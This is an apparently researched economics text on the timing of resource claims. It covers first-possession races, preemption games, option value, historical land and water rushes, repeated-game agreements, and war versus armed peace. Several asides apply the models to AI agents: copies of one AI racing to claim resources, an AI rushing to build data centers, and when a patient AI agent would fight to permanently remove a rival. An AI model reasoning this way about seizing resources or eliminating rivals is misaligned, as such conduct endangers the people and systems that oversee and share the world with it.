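The table shows the result for land that costs 1,000 to claim and now yields 5 a year, if g is 2%.

| Discount rate r | Lone claimant's date | Racing date | Years too early | Value today of the lone claimant's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | year 115.1 | year 89.6 | 25.5 | 2 |
| 3% | year 89.6 | year 34.7 | 54.9 | 136 |
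| 2.5% | year 80.5 | now | 80.5 | 535 |

A race eliminates all the value in the last column. The land is undamaged, but the winner pays 1,000 so early that it ends up no better off than if the land did not exist. Patient agents race earlier and also waste more, because they had more to gain from a well-timed claim.

Even without rivals, a more patient agent claims earlier. In the earlier cases of the free field and the falling price, a patient agent had little reason to hurry. Here the cost is 1,000 whenever the agent pays it, and a lower r makes paying early less of a burden, as with Farzin's mines. But patience affects the race much more. Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% makes the lone claimant's date 35 years earlier and the racing date 90 years earlier.

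Haddock's own example has a yearly cost instead of a one-time one. A farmer's labor and equipment earn 200 a year on a farm in the East. On an empty plot in the West they would earn 200 in some year t, and this figure rises by 10 every year. The best plan is to move in year t, however patient the farmer is. If the first occupant keeps the plot forever and the discount rate is 10%, someone will move ten years earlier, when the plot yields only 100. The early losses then cancel out all the later gains. In this example, someone moves 1/r years too early, where r is the discount rate, so at a rate of 5% they would move 20 years too early, to a plot that yields nothing.

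### As the discount rate approaches the growth rate

As the discount rate r falls towards the income growth rate g, the income at which racing agents claim the land falls towards zero, so they claim it earlier without limit. With g at 2% and r at 2.1%, they claim it 152 years early. If r is below g, land whose income grows forever has infinite value, and Haddock notes that someone would already have occupied it. A lone agent with a discount rate of 0.1% would still wait for the income to reach 1 unit a year, because until then each year of delay saves it more than it loses.

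No income grows at 2% forever, and this matters most for very patient agents. If growth will stop at some date, a race can be too early by at most the number of years of growth that remain. A century of remaining growth could produce a race nearly a century too early, but not a thousand years too early. If income never grows and the cost of claiming never falls, there is no reason to wait, so the land is either worth claiming today or never worth claiming, whether or not there are rivals.

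Lueck and Miceli's r is the market interest rate. As with Hotelling's rule, an agent's own patience affects when it claims a resource only if it can't borrow and lend freely, or if patient agents own enough to lower that rate.

### One patient agent or two

The race is this wasteful only because the agents are identical. If one agent can claim the land for less than its rival can, it can wait past its own break-even date and move just before its rival would break even. It keeps the difference as profit.

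If the cost advantage is large enough, the cheaper claimant can claim the land on its own best date, because its rival would not want the land until later. With g at 2%, this happens if its cost is at most 60% of its rival's when the discount rate r is 5%, a third when r is 3%, and a fifth when r is 2.5%. The costs of patient agents must therefore differ much more before the race disappears. Smaller differences still help. At a discount rate of 2.5%, an agent with half its rival's cost keeps about 79% of what it would gain with no rival.

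Differences in patience work in the same way. In the table's example, an agent with a discount rate of 2.5% that had the land to itself would claim it when the income reached 25 a year. Two rivals with a discount rate of 5% would race for it when the income reached 30. So if the patient agent's only rivals are the impatient ones, it claims the land when it would have anyway, and rivalry wastes nothing. If there is a second agent with a discount rate of 2.5%, one of the two patient agents claims the land today, eighty years earlier. The extreme results therefore require at least two patient agents. Copies of one AI system working for different owners might meet this condition, since they could have the same costs and discount rate.

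Lueck argues that where a race is likely, the law tends to award possession at the stage when claimants differ most, so that one of them can claim at low cost before the others find it worthwhile. Lueck and Miceli point out that this advantage may not last, because rivals can spend money to acquire the lowest-cost claimant's technology, which makes the claimants alike again and wastes that money as well.

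Economists disagree about how much a typical race wastes. Allen (2020), in *Right on Time*, argues that first possession always leads to full waste at the margin, whether the race lasts six minutes or ten years. Allen means that the last person who decides to race expects to gain nothing. People with lower racing costs can still gain, so the total waste depends on how much those costs vary.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that under some conditions, a firm with a tiny head start can deter all its rivals from competing for a patent, so the race never starts. Whether this happens depends on whether a firm that falls behind can leap ahead again. The result applies to races that take sustained effort, in which a rival can see that it is losing and give up. If claiming takes a single payment, a slightly weaker rival will still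 pay whenever the leader waits too long.

### When coming second is worth something

In many contests, unlike in the land model, the second to act still gets something. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a new technology and can see what the other does. The firm that adopts first earns more until the other follows.

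Suppose a machine becomes 5% cheaper every year. A firm with the only machine earns 100 a year, but if two firms have one, each earns 50 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the second firm to buy will do so when the price falls to 500. If it had promised to wait until then, the first firm would buy at 1,000 and gain twice as much as the second.

Without such a promise, each firm would rather go first, so each tries to move before the other. They stop when going first is no better than going second. In this example that happens at a price of 1,500, about eight years before the first firm's preferred date. The first firm then earns 100 a year for 22 years and 50 a year after that, which has a present value of 1,667, or 167 after subtracting the price. The second firm's gain has the same present value, because it earns less but pays only 500, 22 years later.

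Economists call this rent equalization. Smirnov and Wait's *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (2013) describes it as the loss of everything a firm could gain by leading. The firms are still better off than they would be without the machine, because each gets a follower's payoff.

This also puts a limit on how much patience can speed up the race:

| Discount rate r | Years too early if the second firm can follow | Years too early if the first firm shuts the second out |
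|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 35.8 |
| 0.1% | 11.2 | 78.6 |

The second column never rises above 11.3, however patient the firms are, because a patient firm also puts more weight on the later profits it would earn as a follower. So the extreme results for land depend on the winner taking everything. An AI agent would have much less reason to rush if it expected to build its own data center a few years after a rival than if it expected only one data center ever to be built.

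Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if a firm has little to gain by going first, both firms can wait and adopt together at the date that suits them best, and that rents need not be equal when there are more than two firms. In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) explain how a third firm can weaken the race to be first. If being second is much better than being third, firms compete hard for second place, so the second purchase happens early. To have the market to itself for a while, a firm would have to buy even earlier, at a higher price. This isn't worthwhile if a monopoly earns only a little more than each of two firms would, so the first two buy at the same time.

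### Waiting to learn

The cases so far assume that everyone knows what the land will yield. Uncertainty about the yield adds another reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered using a natural area that can never be restored afterward. Someone who expects to learn more about the area's value has a reason to hold back, even if using it now looks worthwhile on average. The OECD defines the resulting quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

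Suppose a forest will be worth either 180 or 60 as farmland, with equal probability, and everyone will learn its value next year. Fencing and clearing it costs 100. An agent that fences and clears it today expects to gain 120 − 100 = 20. An agent that waits a year will clear the forest only if the land is worth 180. Waiting therefore gives it an even chance of gaining 80, which is worth 38 today at a discount rate of 5% and almost 40 at 0.1%. Even an impatient agent should wait if it has no rivals, and a patient one has slightly more reason to.

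If a rival would take the forest in the meantime, waiting is worth nothing, and the agent does better to clear it now for an expected gain of 20. *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games* (Back and Paulsen, 2009) corrects a 2002 model by the economist Steven Grenadier, in which competing firms follow investment plans that don't respond to what the others do. If firms can respond, any of them can gain by investing slightly before the rest. Back and Paulsen find an equilibrium in which competition removes all the value of the option to delay, and every firm invests as soon as it expects to break even.

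But if an agent can claim the forest without clearing it, rivals only give it a reason to claim sooner, and it can still learn more before deciding whether to clear. Suppose the fence costs 10 of the 100 and clearing costs the other 90. The agent can build the fence today and decide about the trees next year. At a discount rate of 5%, this is worth 33, not far below the 38 it would get with no rivals.

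Many legal systems don't let an owner claim a resource and leave it idle. Lueck and Miceli mention "use-it-or-lose-it" rules for minerals, water and trademarks. If the agent had to clear the forest to keep it, its expected gain would return to 20. So a patient agent that would prefer to claim a resource early and use it late may have to use it early as well.

Uncertainty can also prevent a race. *Preemption and rent dissipation under price competition* models two firms that can each invest several times in a market that grows unpredictably. If average growth is close to the risk-free interest rate, or if demand is very volatile, the firms waste none of the potential profit. This is nearly the opposite of the result for land, where the waste was greatest when r was close to g. One important difference is that a single early investment doesn't permanently settle the contest between the firms.

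### The Oklahoma land rushes

At noon on April 22, 1889, the United States government opened part of what is now Oklahoma to settlers, who raced in on horses and in wagons to claim 160-acre plots. By nightfall they had claimed more than 11,000, according to *What Was the Oklahoma Land Rush* (History.com). More rushes followed in the 1890s. The government also used a lottery. Bohanon and Coelho (1998) point out in *The Costs of Free Land* that chance determined the winners of the lottery instead of speed.

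In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) adapted Barzel's model to a race with a fixed start. Nobody could legally claim a plot before the starting signal, so people competed by traveling faster instead of by moving years earlier. If Barzel was right, they should have raced harder when the land was better and when traveling fast was easier.

To test this, Allen and Leonard collected data on the timing and location of over 73,000 homestead claims from five land rushes and one lottery. As predicted, people raced faster where the land was better and where racing cost less, which implies that racing used up some of the land's potential value.

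This is good evidence that people spend more to be first when the prize is larger. It is weaker evidence about the total waste, which Allen and Leonard infer from speed. Land records also suggest that far fewer people took part than newspapers reported at the time, which would have made the races less wasteful. The study doesn't test whether patient people race harder, because nobody measured the settlers' discount rates. In the model, patience matters because it makes land more valuable, and the finding about land quality supports one step of that argument.

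### Water in the American West

Settlers in the western United States claimed water from streams under a rule called prior appropriation. The first person to divert a quantity of water and put it to beneficial use gained a lasting right to that quantity, ahead of anyone who came later. Leonard and Libecap's *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* studies these rights, which 18 states use, with a focus on Colorado. It concludes that there was no basis for the kind of waste Barzel described, even during a rush.

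One reason is that early claimants helped others learn which sites were best, which nobody knew at first. People who waited could use that information, but fewer good sites remained for them. The rule rewarded those who searched and let them define a claim by describing only their own diversion instead of the whole river. The rights later became a basis for trade in water and investment in dams and canals. Claimants also had to use the water, so they had little reason to claim it decades before it was worth anything.

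Leonard and Libecap's conclusion holds only if searching reveals what a site is like, the site's characteristics are stable, and others respect each claim. The flow of the streams wasn't stable. Settlers didn't foresee how much it would fall in droughts, so they claimed too much water and built too much infrastructure to divert it.

Other cases are just as disputed. Lueck and Miceli cite some studies that attribute wasteful races over homesteads and water to first possession, and others that found little waste in homesteading, mining, patents and the radio spectrum.

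### Claims that hold

Instead of a race, Haddock would rather the government take ownership of unclaimed land and auction it once it becomes worth using. Bidders then compete on price, and the land's value goes to the government instead of being wasted. Lueck and Miceli reply that auctions have their own costs, because the government must survey the land, protect it, run the sale and resist interest groups that want to change the rules.

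Another remedy is to make ownership temporary, as patents do. In the land example, suppose the winner's claim expires after a fixed period and the land then passes to the government. At a discount rate of 5%, a period of 31 years would make racing agents wait until the date a lone claimant would choose. At 2.5%, the period could be 45 years. A much shorter period would make them wait too long.

Both the model and the remedies assume that a claim holds once someone has made it. But in Oklahoma, about 5,000 claims were still in dispute in 1892, according to *What Was the Oklahoma Land Rush*, and some cases reached the Supreme Court.

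The risk of losing a claim delays patient agents most. If the owner has a 2.5% chance each year of losing the land permanently, agents in the example with a discount rate of 5% would race 30 years later than if their claims were secure. Those with a discount rate of 2.5% would race 90 years later, because most of the land's value to them lay in the distant future. A lone claimant would delay its claim by just as much, so the race would still be too early by the same number of years as before.

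Guarding a claim has a similar effect. If guards cost 10 units a year, they add 200 units to the cost of claiming the land at a discount rate of 5%, 400 at 2.5%, and 10,000 at 0.1%, which is ten times the original cost. A very patient agent therefore gains most from an early claim when the claim needs almost no defense, for example because a court or treaty protects it cheaply.

Haddock doubts that being first has mattered much in history. The Normans invaded England knowing that the Saxons had been there before them, and the Saxons had taken the land from the Britons. Settlers could claim land in the American interior only because the law did not recognize Native Americans, who had been there first, as owners. An early claim is worth little if a stronger rival can take the land as soon as it becomes valuable. The outcome then depends on whether the rival would be willing to fight for it.

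## When patience keeps rivals peaceful and when it makes them fight

Whether a rival will fight for a resource depends partly on how much both sides value the future. Patience can make agents keep a bargain, because an agent that cheats today risks losing many years of cooperation. It can also make them fight, because a victory today may bring benefits for years afterward. Economists have modeled both effects, and their models differ mainly in what happens to the loser.

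### Agreements backed by a threat

In most of the common-pool models above, users based their choices only on the remaining stock, so nobody could punish a cheat. If users can also react to each other's past choices, they can agree to take little and threaten to take a lot if anyone breaks the agreement.

The folk theorem describes what such threats can achieve. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, summarize it for games repeated forever. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did.

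Sharing a stock differs from a repeated game because what users take this year changes what they can take next year. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, applied threats to the fish war. In the model, countries agree to limit their catches and go back to the Markov-perfect equilibrium if the agreement collapses. Cave found that this threat could leave the countries better off than in that equilibrium. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, then proved a folk theorem for a wide range of games in which circumstances change.

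According to Fudenberg and Yamamoto, Dutta's theorem covers games that no single player can make irreversible. A fishery could meet this condition if no country could wipe out the fish by itself, but a pile of coal can't, because nobody can put back burned coal. Agreements over coal may still hold, but we have to check each case.

### Two users and a pile of coal

Suppose two users with logarithmic utility share a stock S that never grows. They agree to extract as a sole owner would, so each takes a share (1−β)/2 of the stock every period. If either takes more, both revert permanently to the Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which each takes a share (1−β)/(2−β). *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?* (De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, 2018) derives the condition for this agreement to hold.

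A cheat knows that its partner will take the agreed amount this period, which leaves (1+β)S/2. Its best choice is to take a share 1−β of that, which is 1+β times its agreed amount. From the next period on, the stock is smaller than it would have been and both users deplete it faster. Working through the later periods, the cheat's use t periods after cheating is

(1+β)/(2−β)ᵗ

times what it would have been under the agreement. This starts above 1 and keeps falling. With logarithmic utility, the cheat's total gain is the discounted sum of the logarithms of these ratios, which comes to

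ln(1+β)/(1−β) − β ln(2−β)/(1−β)².

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that

ln(2−β)/(1−β) ≥ ln(1+β)/β.

Both sides have the form ln(1+x)/x, with x equal to 1−β on the left and β on the right. Since this expression falls as x rises, the condition holds exactly when 1−β ≤ β. So the agreement holds if β is at least 1/2 and fails if β is lower.

The table shows what one user gets from a stock of 100 units if it keeps the agreement or breaks it in the first period.

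| | β = 0.4, keeps it | β = 0.4, cheats | β = 0.6, keeps it | β = 0.6, cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 30 | 42 | 20 | 32 |
| Period 2 | 12 | 10.5 | 12 | 13.7 |
| Period 3 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Period 4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Gain in total utility from cheating | | 0.04 | | −0.09 |

A β of 1/2 is a very easy threshold to meet, since it corresponds to a discount rate of 100% per period. A period in this model is the time the other user takes to respond. If users extracted once per period, the agreement would hold even if a response took 14 years at a discount rate of 5% a year, or 693 years at 0.1% a year.

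The threshold is also 1/2 for any number of users. In a larger group, a user gains more by cheating because the others leave more to take, but also loses more when overuse returns.

Threats matter even more for users with weaker diminishing returns. With an α of 0.25, two users without an agreement take more than 90% of the stock in the first period, however patient they are. If they can threaten each other in the same way, they can keep to a sole owner's plan at a discount rate of 1%, but not at 5%. At 1%, they would take only 4% of the stock in the first period. So patience can greatly help conserve a common pool, provided that users remember who cheated and respond.

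### What can go wrong with an agreement

The threat in the example lasts forever, but after someone cheats, both users would gain by forgiving the cheat and sharing the remaining coal sensibly. A user that expects forgiveness has less reason not to cheat. Cave therefore also looked for agreements that would survive such renegotiation, and concluded that repeated or severe cheating limits how much cooperation is possible.

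Users also may not know who cheated. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006) studies a fishery where everyone can see how many fish remain but not how much each user caught. If the stock is too low, all users overfish for one period, at a loss to themselves, and then let the fish recover. If they don't overfish enough, the punishment starts again. The threat is credible because taking the loss is the quickest way back to cooperation.

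In a numerical example, Tarui and colleagues found that cooperation was easier to sustain with four users than with three. With four users, each gets a smaller share of the cooperative profit but also bears less of the cost of punishing a cheat. In still larger groups, the smaller share matters more and cooperation becomes harder.

Even when an agreement would hold, agents may not reach it. The folk theorem allows a huge number of equilibria, including wasteful ones, and patient agents have more reason to argue about the terms because they care more about the long-term effects. The political scientist James Fearon predicted in 1998 that costly standoffs would be more common between leaders who discount the future little.

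### Paying for peace every year

Threats of this kind work only if the victim of cheating can still carry them out, which it can't if its rival has destroyed it. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that in a model of conflict, valuing the future more can make the outcome less efficient, because agents have more to gain from future resources and so spend more on fighting over them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) found that greater patience can also make agents choose war over a settlement, even if neither side misjudges the other.

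*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives a simple version of this argument. Two sides compete for a prize available every period, such as the income from a territory. They can't make a binding agreement to disarm, so even in peacetime both must pay for arms to protect their share. If they fight, the war destroys part of that period's prize, but the winner gets the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms.

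Let E be both sides' combined spending on arms per period and D the value that a war destroys. The sides can divide the prize however they like, so they settle if peace leaves more to divide. War costs them D once. Peace costs them E in every later period, which has a present value of βE/(1−β), or E/r. Fighting therefore pays when E/r is greater than D, which is the same as

β > D/(E + D).

At a discount rate of 5%, war is better than an armed peace if it destroys less than 20 years' worth of spending on arms. At 1% the limit is 100 years' worth, and at 0.1% it is 1,000. Patience matters far more here than in the earlier calculation about seizing control, because war does its damage at the start, while peace requires spending on arms forever.

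The two sides in this model can be identical and know everything about each other, and neither is greedy, mistaken or in decline. McBride and Skaperdas also report that the main result still holds if a side has to lose several battles before it is eliminated.

However, the model assumes that agents don't mind risk. Suppose the prize is 100 a year, the sides are equally strong and each spends 10 a year on arms. If they stay at peace, each side has 40 a year left after paying for arms. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting 100 a year or nothing. An agent with an α of 0, such as the bolt-maker, gets 40 from peace and 50 on average from war, so it fights if it is patient enough. An agent whose yearly benefit is the square root of its income (α = 0.5) gets a benefit of 6.3 from peace and 5 on average from war, so it won't fight, however patient it is.

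Patience can also increase spending on arms when each side chooses how much to spend. In one version of McBride and Skaperdas's model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and the two sides together spend half the value of what they are fighting over. If a war destroys half of one period's prize, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 increases that value from 9.5 to 19.5 times one period's prize, so spending on arms roughly doubles too. Higher spending makes peace more expensive, so war becomes the better choice at lower levels of patience than it would if spending were fixed.

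### Splitting or flipping

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The instructions didn't mention war. Each student played with a series of partners for a prize of 100 points per round and chose between "split" and "flip".

If both players chose to split, they shared the prize in every round and each paid a fee of 30 points, which left each with 20. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. In the first round, the flip destroyed 30 points and both players still paid the fee, so the winner got 40 points and the loser lost 30. In any later round, the winner got 100 points and the loser got nothing.

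After each round, the computer decided at random whether there would be another. The probability of another round plays the role of β. With E = 60 and D = 30, the model predicts that players will flip if this probability is above 1/3.

| Probability of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Players who chose to flip | Pairs in which at least one player flipped |
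|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | about 50% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

The rise from 27% to 63% is strong evidence that a longer future made players choose conflict more often. The rate of conflict did not differ significantly overall between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75, even though flipping had a much larger advantage at 0.75. The economist Pedro Dal Bó used the same three probabilities in a 2005 experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, where players can punish each other in later rounds. In that experiment, a longer future led to more cooperation.

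The experiment is weaker evidence about whether real rivals would find a way to keep the peace. Players made only one choice per partner, couldn't choose how much to spend on arms and couldn't build up trust. The rules also guaranteed that the loser would be powerless. So the experiment shows how people respond when the payoffs favor conflict, but not how often payoffs outside the laboratory do.

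### A rival that is getting stronger

War can also benefit an agent whose rival is gaining strength. In a model that Fearon published in 1995, two sides divide a resource every period, and either can fight for permanent control of it. One side knows that its rival will have a better chance of winning from the second period on. Peace may then be impossible, because the rising side can't commit to not using its strength later. The political scientist Robert Powell treats many wars as commitment problems of this kind.

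Suppose the resource is worth 1 per period. The rising side would win a war today with probability p₁ and a later war with probability p₂, and fighting costs the declining side c. The most that the rising side can offer today is the whole resource. The declining side fights anyway if

βp₂ − p₁ > c(1−β)².

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested this model in an experiment with p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7 and c = 0.2. At a β of 0.7, the declining side expects a total of 2.13 units from fighting now, but only 1.56 from accepting the whole resource today and a weak position later. At a β of 0.3, it expects 0.8 from fighting and 1.07 from accepting, so its rival can keep the peace by offering about 73% of the resource in the first period. Peace holds below a β of exactly 0.5 and fails above it, whereas the agreement over coal, by coincidence, starts to hold at that same value.

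As β approaches 1, the condition for war becomes p₂ > p₁. An agent with nearly perfect patience would therefore fight to prevent almost any permanent loss of strength, because it would suffer the loss for so long.

Tingley recruited 72 people and used the probability of another round as β. Once they had some experience of the game, the declining side rejected 51% of first-period offers at a β of 0.3 and 63% at 0.7, which is weak evidence for the prediction (p = 0.08). The difference was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, where the rejection rates were 45% and 61%. Many people at the lower β probably rejected offers for being too small, since the average offer was 63% of the resource and 73% was needed to prevent a fight.

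Peace can fail even when shifts in strength are temporary. Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, considers firms whose financial strength rises and falls at random and that can cut prices until their rivals go bankrupt. Suppose the stronger of two firms has a 70% chance of winning a price war. If the firms are very patient, the stronger one won't accept much less than 70% of all future profits, because it could expect about that much from a price war. But its rival could wait to become the stronger firm and then demand 70% too. No agreement can give both firms 70%, so the firm that is stronger at the start begins a price war almost immediately.

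Wiseman proves that under certain conditions, the only possible outcome for patient firms is a price war that lasts until at most one firm is left. One of Wiseman's historical examples is the price war between steamboat lines from 1824 to 1826, when Cornelius Vanderbilt's line at one point carried passengers for free and gave them dinner. The competing line eventually collapsed. Dutta's theorem doesn't apply to such cases, because bankruptcy is irreversible.

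Possible new competitors can give firms a reason to keep their existing rivals in business, because a newcomer might risk a price war against a single firm but not against several. Wiseman shows that the possibility of entry can therefore make peaceful agreements easier to sustain.

### Dividing a common pool by force

In De Luca and colleagues' model of a common pool, either of two users can use violence to divide the stock into two equal private halves. Doing so destroys part of a large stock but none of a small one. Users have a reason to divide the stock eventually, because each can then use its own half without interference.

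This prospect undermines the agreement long before anyone uses force. Once the users have divided the stock, neither can punish the other by taking too much, so the threat of returning to overuse forever can't deter cheating in the last period before the division. If both will cheat then, nothing deters them from cheating in the period before, and so on back to the start.

To test this, De Luca and colleagues had 116 students at the University of York share pools of 40 points in pairs. Whatever the players left grew by 30% each round. A player could take a low share of 15% or a higher share, which was 23% if both players chose it. Either could instead choose "chance", which divided the pool and put both players on the best extraction plan from then on. For half of the students, dividing the pool always destroyed 60% of it. For the others, dividing the pool destroyed less as it shrank, and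 nothing once it fell below 25 points. β was 0.7, high enough for an agreement to hold when dividing the pool destroyed too much of it.

When dividing the pool could be cheap, players chose the low share 16 percentage points less often in the first round, even though hardly anyone divided the pool that early. Players whose previous partner had divided the pool were less likely to choose the low share at the start of their next game. Both findings support the explanation that players overused the pool because they expected someone to divide it.

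Cooperation was uncommon even when force was not worth using. Players in that group were patient enough for an agreement, and the model has an equilibrium in which they always choose the low share, but they chose it only 23% of the time.

The option of dividing the pool can also help users. In the model, with the experiment's numbers, a perfect agreement is better for each user than permanent overuse by as much as a 20% increase in the amount that user gets every round. Overusing the pool for two rounds and then dividing it is better by the equivalent of about a 9% increase. So the option harms users who would otherwise have kept an agreement, but helps those who would never have had one.

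### Losers that recover and treaties that bind

The effect of patience depends partly on whether the loser can retaliate. Suppose two rivals have disarmed and each gets 50 a year from a shared prize of 100. One of them could secretly spend 30 on arms and seize the whole prize this year, leaving it 70 after paying for the arms. If the victim recovers, both rivals arm from next year on and get 20 a year each, as in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment. If the victim doesn't recover, the attacker gets 100 in every later year.

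| β | Stay disarmed | Attack a rival that recovers | Attack a rival that never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63 | 75 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 90 | 170 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 250 | 970 |

*Present value to the attacker.*

If the rival can recover, disarmament is stable once the patience parameter β reaches 0.4, and more patience makes it safer. If the rival can't recover, attacking is the better choice at every β, and its advantage grows with patience. In De Luca and colleagues' model, both users survive and each gets half of the resource. The threat of overuse fails there because they no longer share the resource, so one user's overuse can't hurt the other.

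Whether rivals fight also depends on whether agreements about arms can be binding. If inspectors could reliably stop a secret attack before it began, neither side would have to pay for arms. E would then be zero and McBride and Skaperdas's threshold would rise to 1, so even a very patient agent would have no reason to fight. Partial limits may be possible without inspectors. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), two states can limit their military competition, but only up to a point set by the temptation to attack. Fearon adds that arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays for the arms.

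Patience makes both victory and a binding treaty more valuable. If two rivals together spend 60 a year on arms, permanently ending that spending has a present value of 1,200 at a discount rate of 5%, and 60,000 at 0.1%. One rival could end it by winning a war, or they could pay for courts, inspectors or other institutions that make disarmament safe. McBride and Skaperdas expect agents that value the future more to invest more in such institutions.

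The prediction that a patient AI agent is more willing to fight holds only if the agent could remove its rival for good. Keeping the peace must also take a lot of resources, with no less wasteful way to make promises binding. Finally, the agent's returns from extra resources must diminish slowly enough for the gamble to be worthwhile. A rival that could restore itself from backups would be hard to remove permanently, so a patient agent would have more reason to keep an agreement with it.

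## Stocks that decay if left alone, from storage losses to stars

An owner with no rivals can still lose a resource by waiting, because logs rot, steel rusts and batteries run down. For some goals, this decay gives even a very patient agent a reason to use its stock quickly, but for others it makes no difference or even leads the agent to use the stock more slowly.

### Rot and the sole owner

If a share δ of the secure stock in the cake-eating problem rots each year, a unit saved for next year shrinks to 1 − δ units. The owner also discounts the benefit of using it later at rate r. The owner is therefore indifferent between using the unit now and saving it only if the value of an extra unit rises at a rate of about r + δ a year. An extra unit is worth x^(−α) when use is x, so use must fall at a rate of about (r + δ)/α a year.

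If the owner always uses the same share u of the stock, the stock shrinks at the rate u + δ, and use shrinks at the same rate. Therefore u + δ = (r + δ)/α, which gives

u = (r + (1−α)δ)/α.

Decay, like rivals in a common pool, lowers the return on saving but also makes later units scarcer. With logarithmic utility (α = 1), these effects again cancel, and the owner uses the same share as without decay. Decay speeds up use if α is below 1 and slows it if α is above 1.

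| α | r = 5%, no decay | r = 5%, δ = 2% | r = 0.1%, no decay | r = 0.1%, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 12% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 4% | 3.6% | 0.08% | no best plan |

*Share of the stock used per year, in continuous time.*

Decay makes the most difference to patient owners with weak diminishing returns. With an α of 0.5, it raises the impatient owner's rate of use by a fifth but multiplies the patient owner's by 11. Even an owner with a discount rate of zero, who had no best plan without decay, now uses 2% of the stock a year. Spreading use more thinly leaves more wood to rot, so waiting is worthwhile only up to a point.

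The owner with a discount rate of zero uses half of its wood and loses the other half. Less patient owners waste less, and one with a discount rate of 5% uses 86% of the stock before it rots. The contrast is sharper with logarithmic utility, where an owner with a rate of 5% uses 71% of its stock and one with a rate of 0.1% uses only 5%. So a patient owner can lose nearly everything to rot while following its best plan, because it wants to keep something for the distant future.

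In the last row of the table, the patient owner has no best plan, because the total harm from scarcity is infinite under every plan. However little the owner uses, the amount available for later years falls by at least 2% a year. With an α of 1.25, the harm from this scarcity grows by at least 0.5% a year, while the owner discounts it by only 0.1% a year.

Patient owners have a much stronger reason to keep their wood from rotting. With an α of 0.5, an owner with a discount rate of 5% would give up 17% of its wood to preserve the rest perfectly, while an owner with a rate of 0.1% would give up 91%.

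In the earlier example of the bolt-maker's slow factory, a patient agent had little reason to build a faster one, but it has more reason if the steel rusts. If 2% of the steel rusts each year, an agent with a discount rate of 0.1% gets only 53% of the value of using all the steel today. Doubling the factory's speed raises this to 68%. Without rust, doubling the speed raises it only from 95% to 98%.

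A steady loss of 2% a year also differs from a 2% chance each year of losing everything, though the average loss is the same. With an α of 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.1%, an owner uses 2.2% a year of a stock of wood that rots and 4.2% of one that might burn down. The first owner saves because it expects to be short of wood later. The second will either still have all the wood it saved or have none, in which case saving was useless.

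For an owner that sells its stock, decay changes Hotelling's rule. Suppose oil has a net value of $20 a barrel today, the interest rate is 5%, and 2% of any stored oil leaks away each year. The owner will hold oil only if it expects a net value of at least $21.43 next year, compared with $21 if nothing leaked. The net price must therefore rise at about the interest rate plus the decay rate (r + δ), as it did for Sinn's oil firms, whose oil seeped to their neighbors. An owner that can trade can also avoid decay by selling its perishable goods and buying land or gold, so a patient agent in a market may end up holding very little that rots.

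### Rot in the forest and rot in the shed

So far we have assumed that a stock decays at the same rate whether it is left in place or stored. But trees start to rot once they are felled, while fruit spoils more slowly in a cold store than on the ground. An agent that doesn't need a resource yet has to compare how fast it would decay in place and in storage.

Let δₚ be the yearly loss if a unit stays in place and δₛ the yearly loss once the agent has taken and stored it. Taking a unit costs k, and a stored unit will be worth v next year. If the agent takes a unit today, it pays k now and has 1 − δₛ units next year. If it waits, 1 − δₚ units will remain, each worth v − k. Taking it today is better if

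(δₚ − δₛ)v > (r + δₚ)k.

The left side is the value of what the agent saves from decay by taking the unit early. The right side is the value of what the agent uses up by taking it early. The agent spends k a year sooner, and it also spends more to move the share of the stock that would otherwise have decayed before the agent arrived.

Suppose a storm has blown down some trees. The logs lose 10% a year on the wet ground and would lose 2% a year in a shed. A log in the shed will be worth 100 next year, and hauling one there costs 50. Hauling the logs now is better under the formula if the discount rate r is below 6%. A patient agent hauls them at once, and an agent with a discount rate of 10% leaves them where they are. Patience favors early extraction here because a patient agent hardly minds paying for the hauling early, though it still has no reason to burn the logs soon.

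If the resource decays faster after the agent takes it, the left side is negative, so the agent should leave the stock in place whatever its discount rate. This applies to healthy trees and to anything that keeps better in the ground than in a tank.

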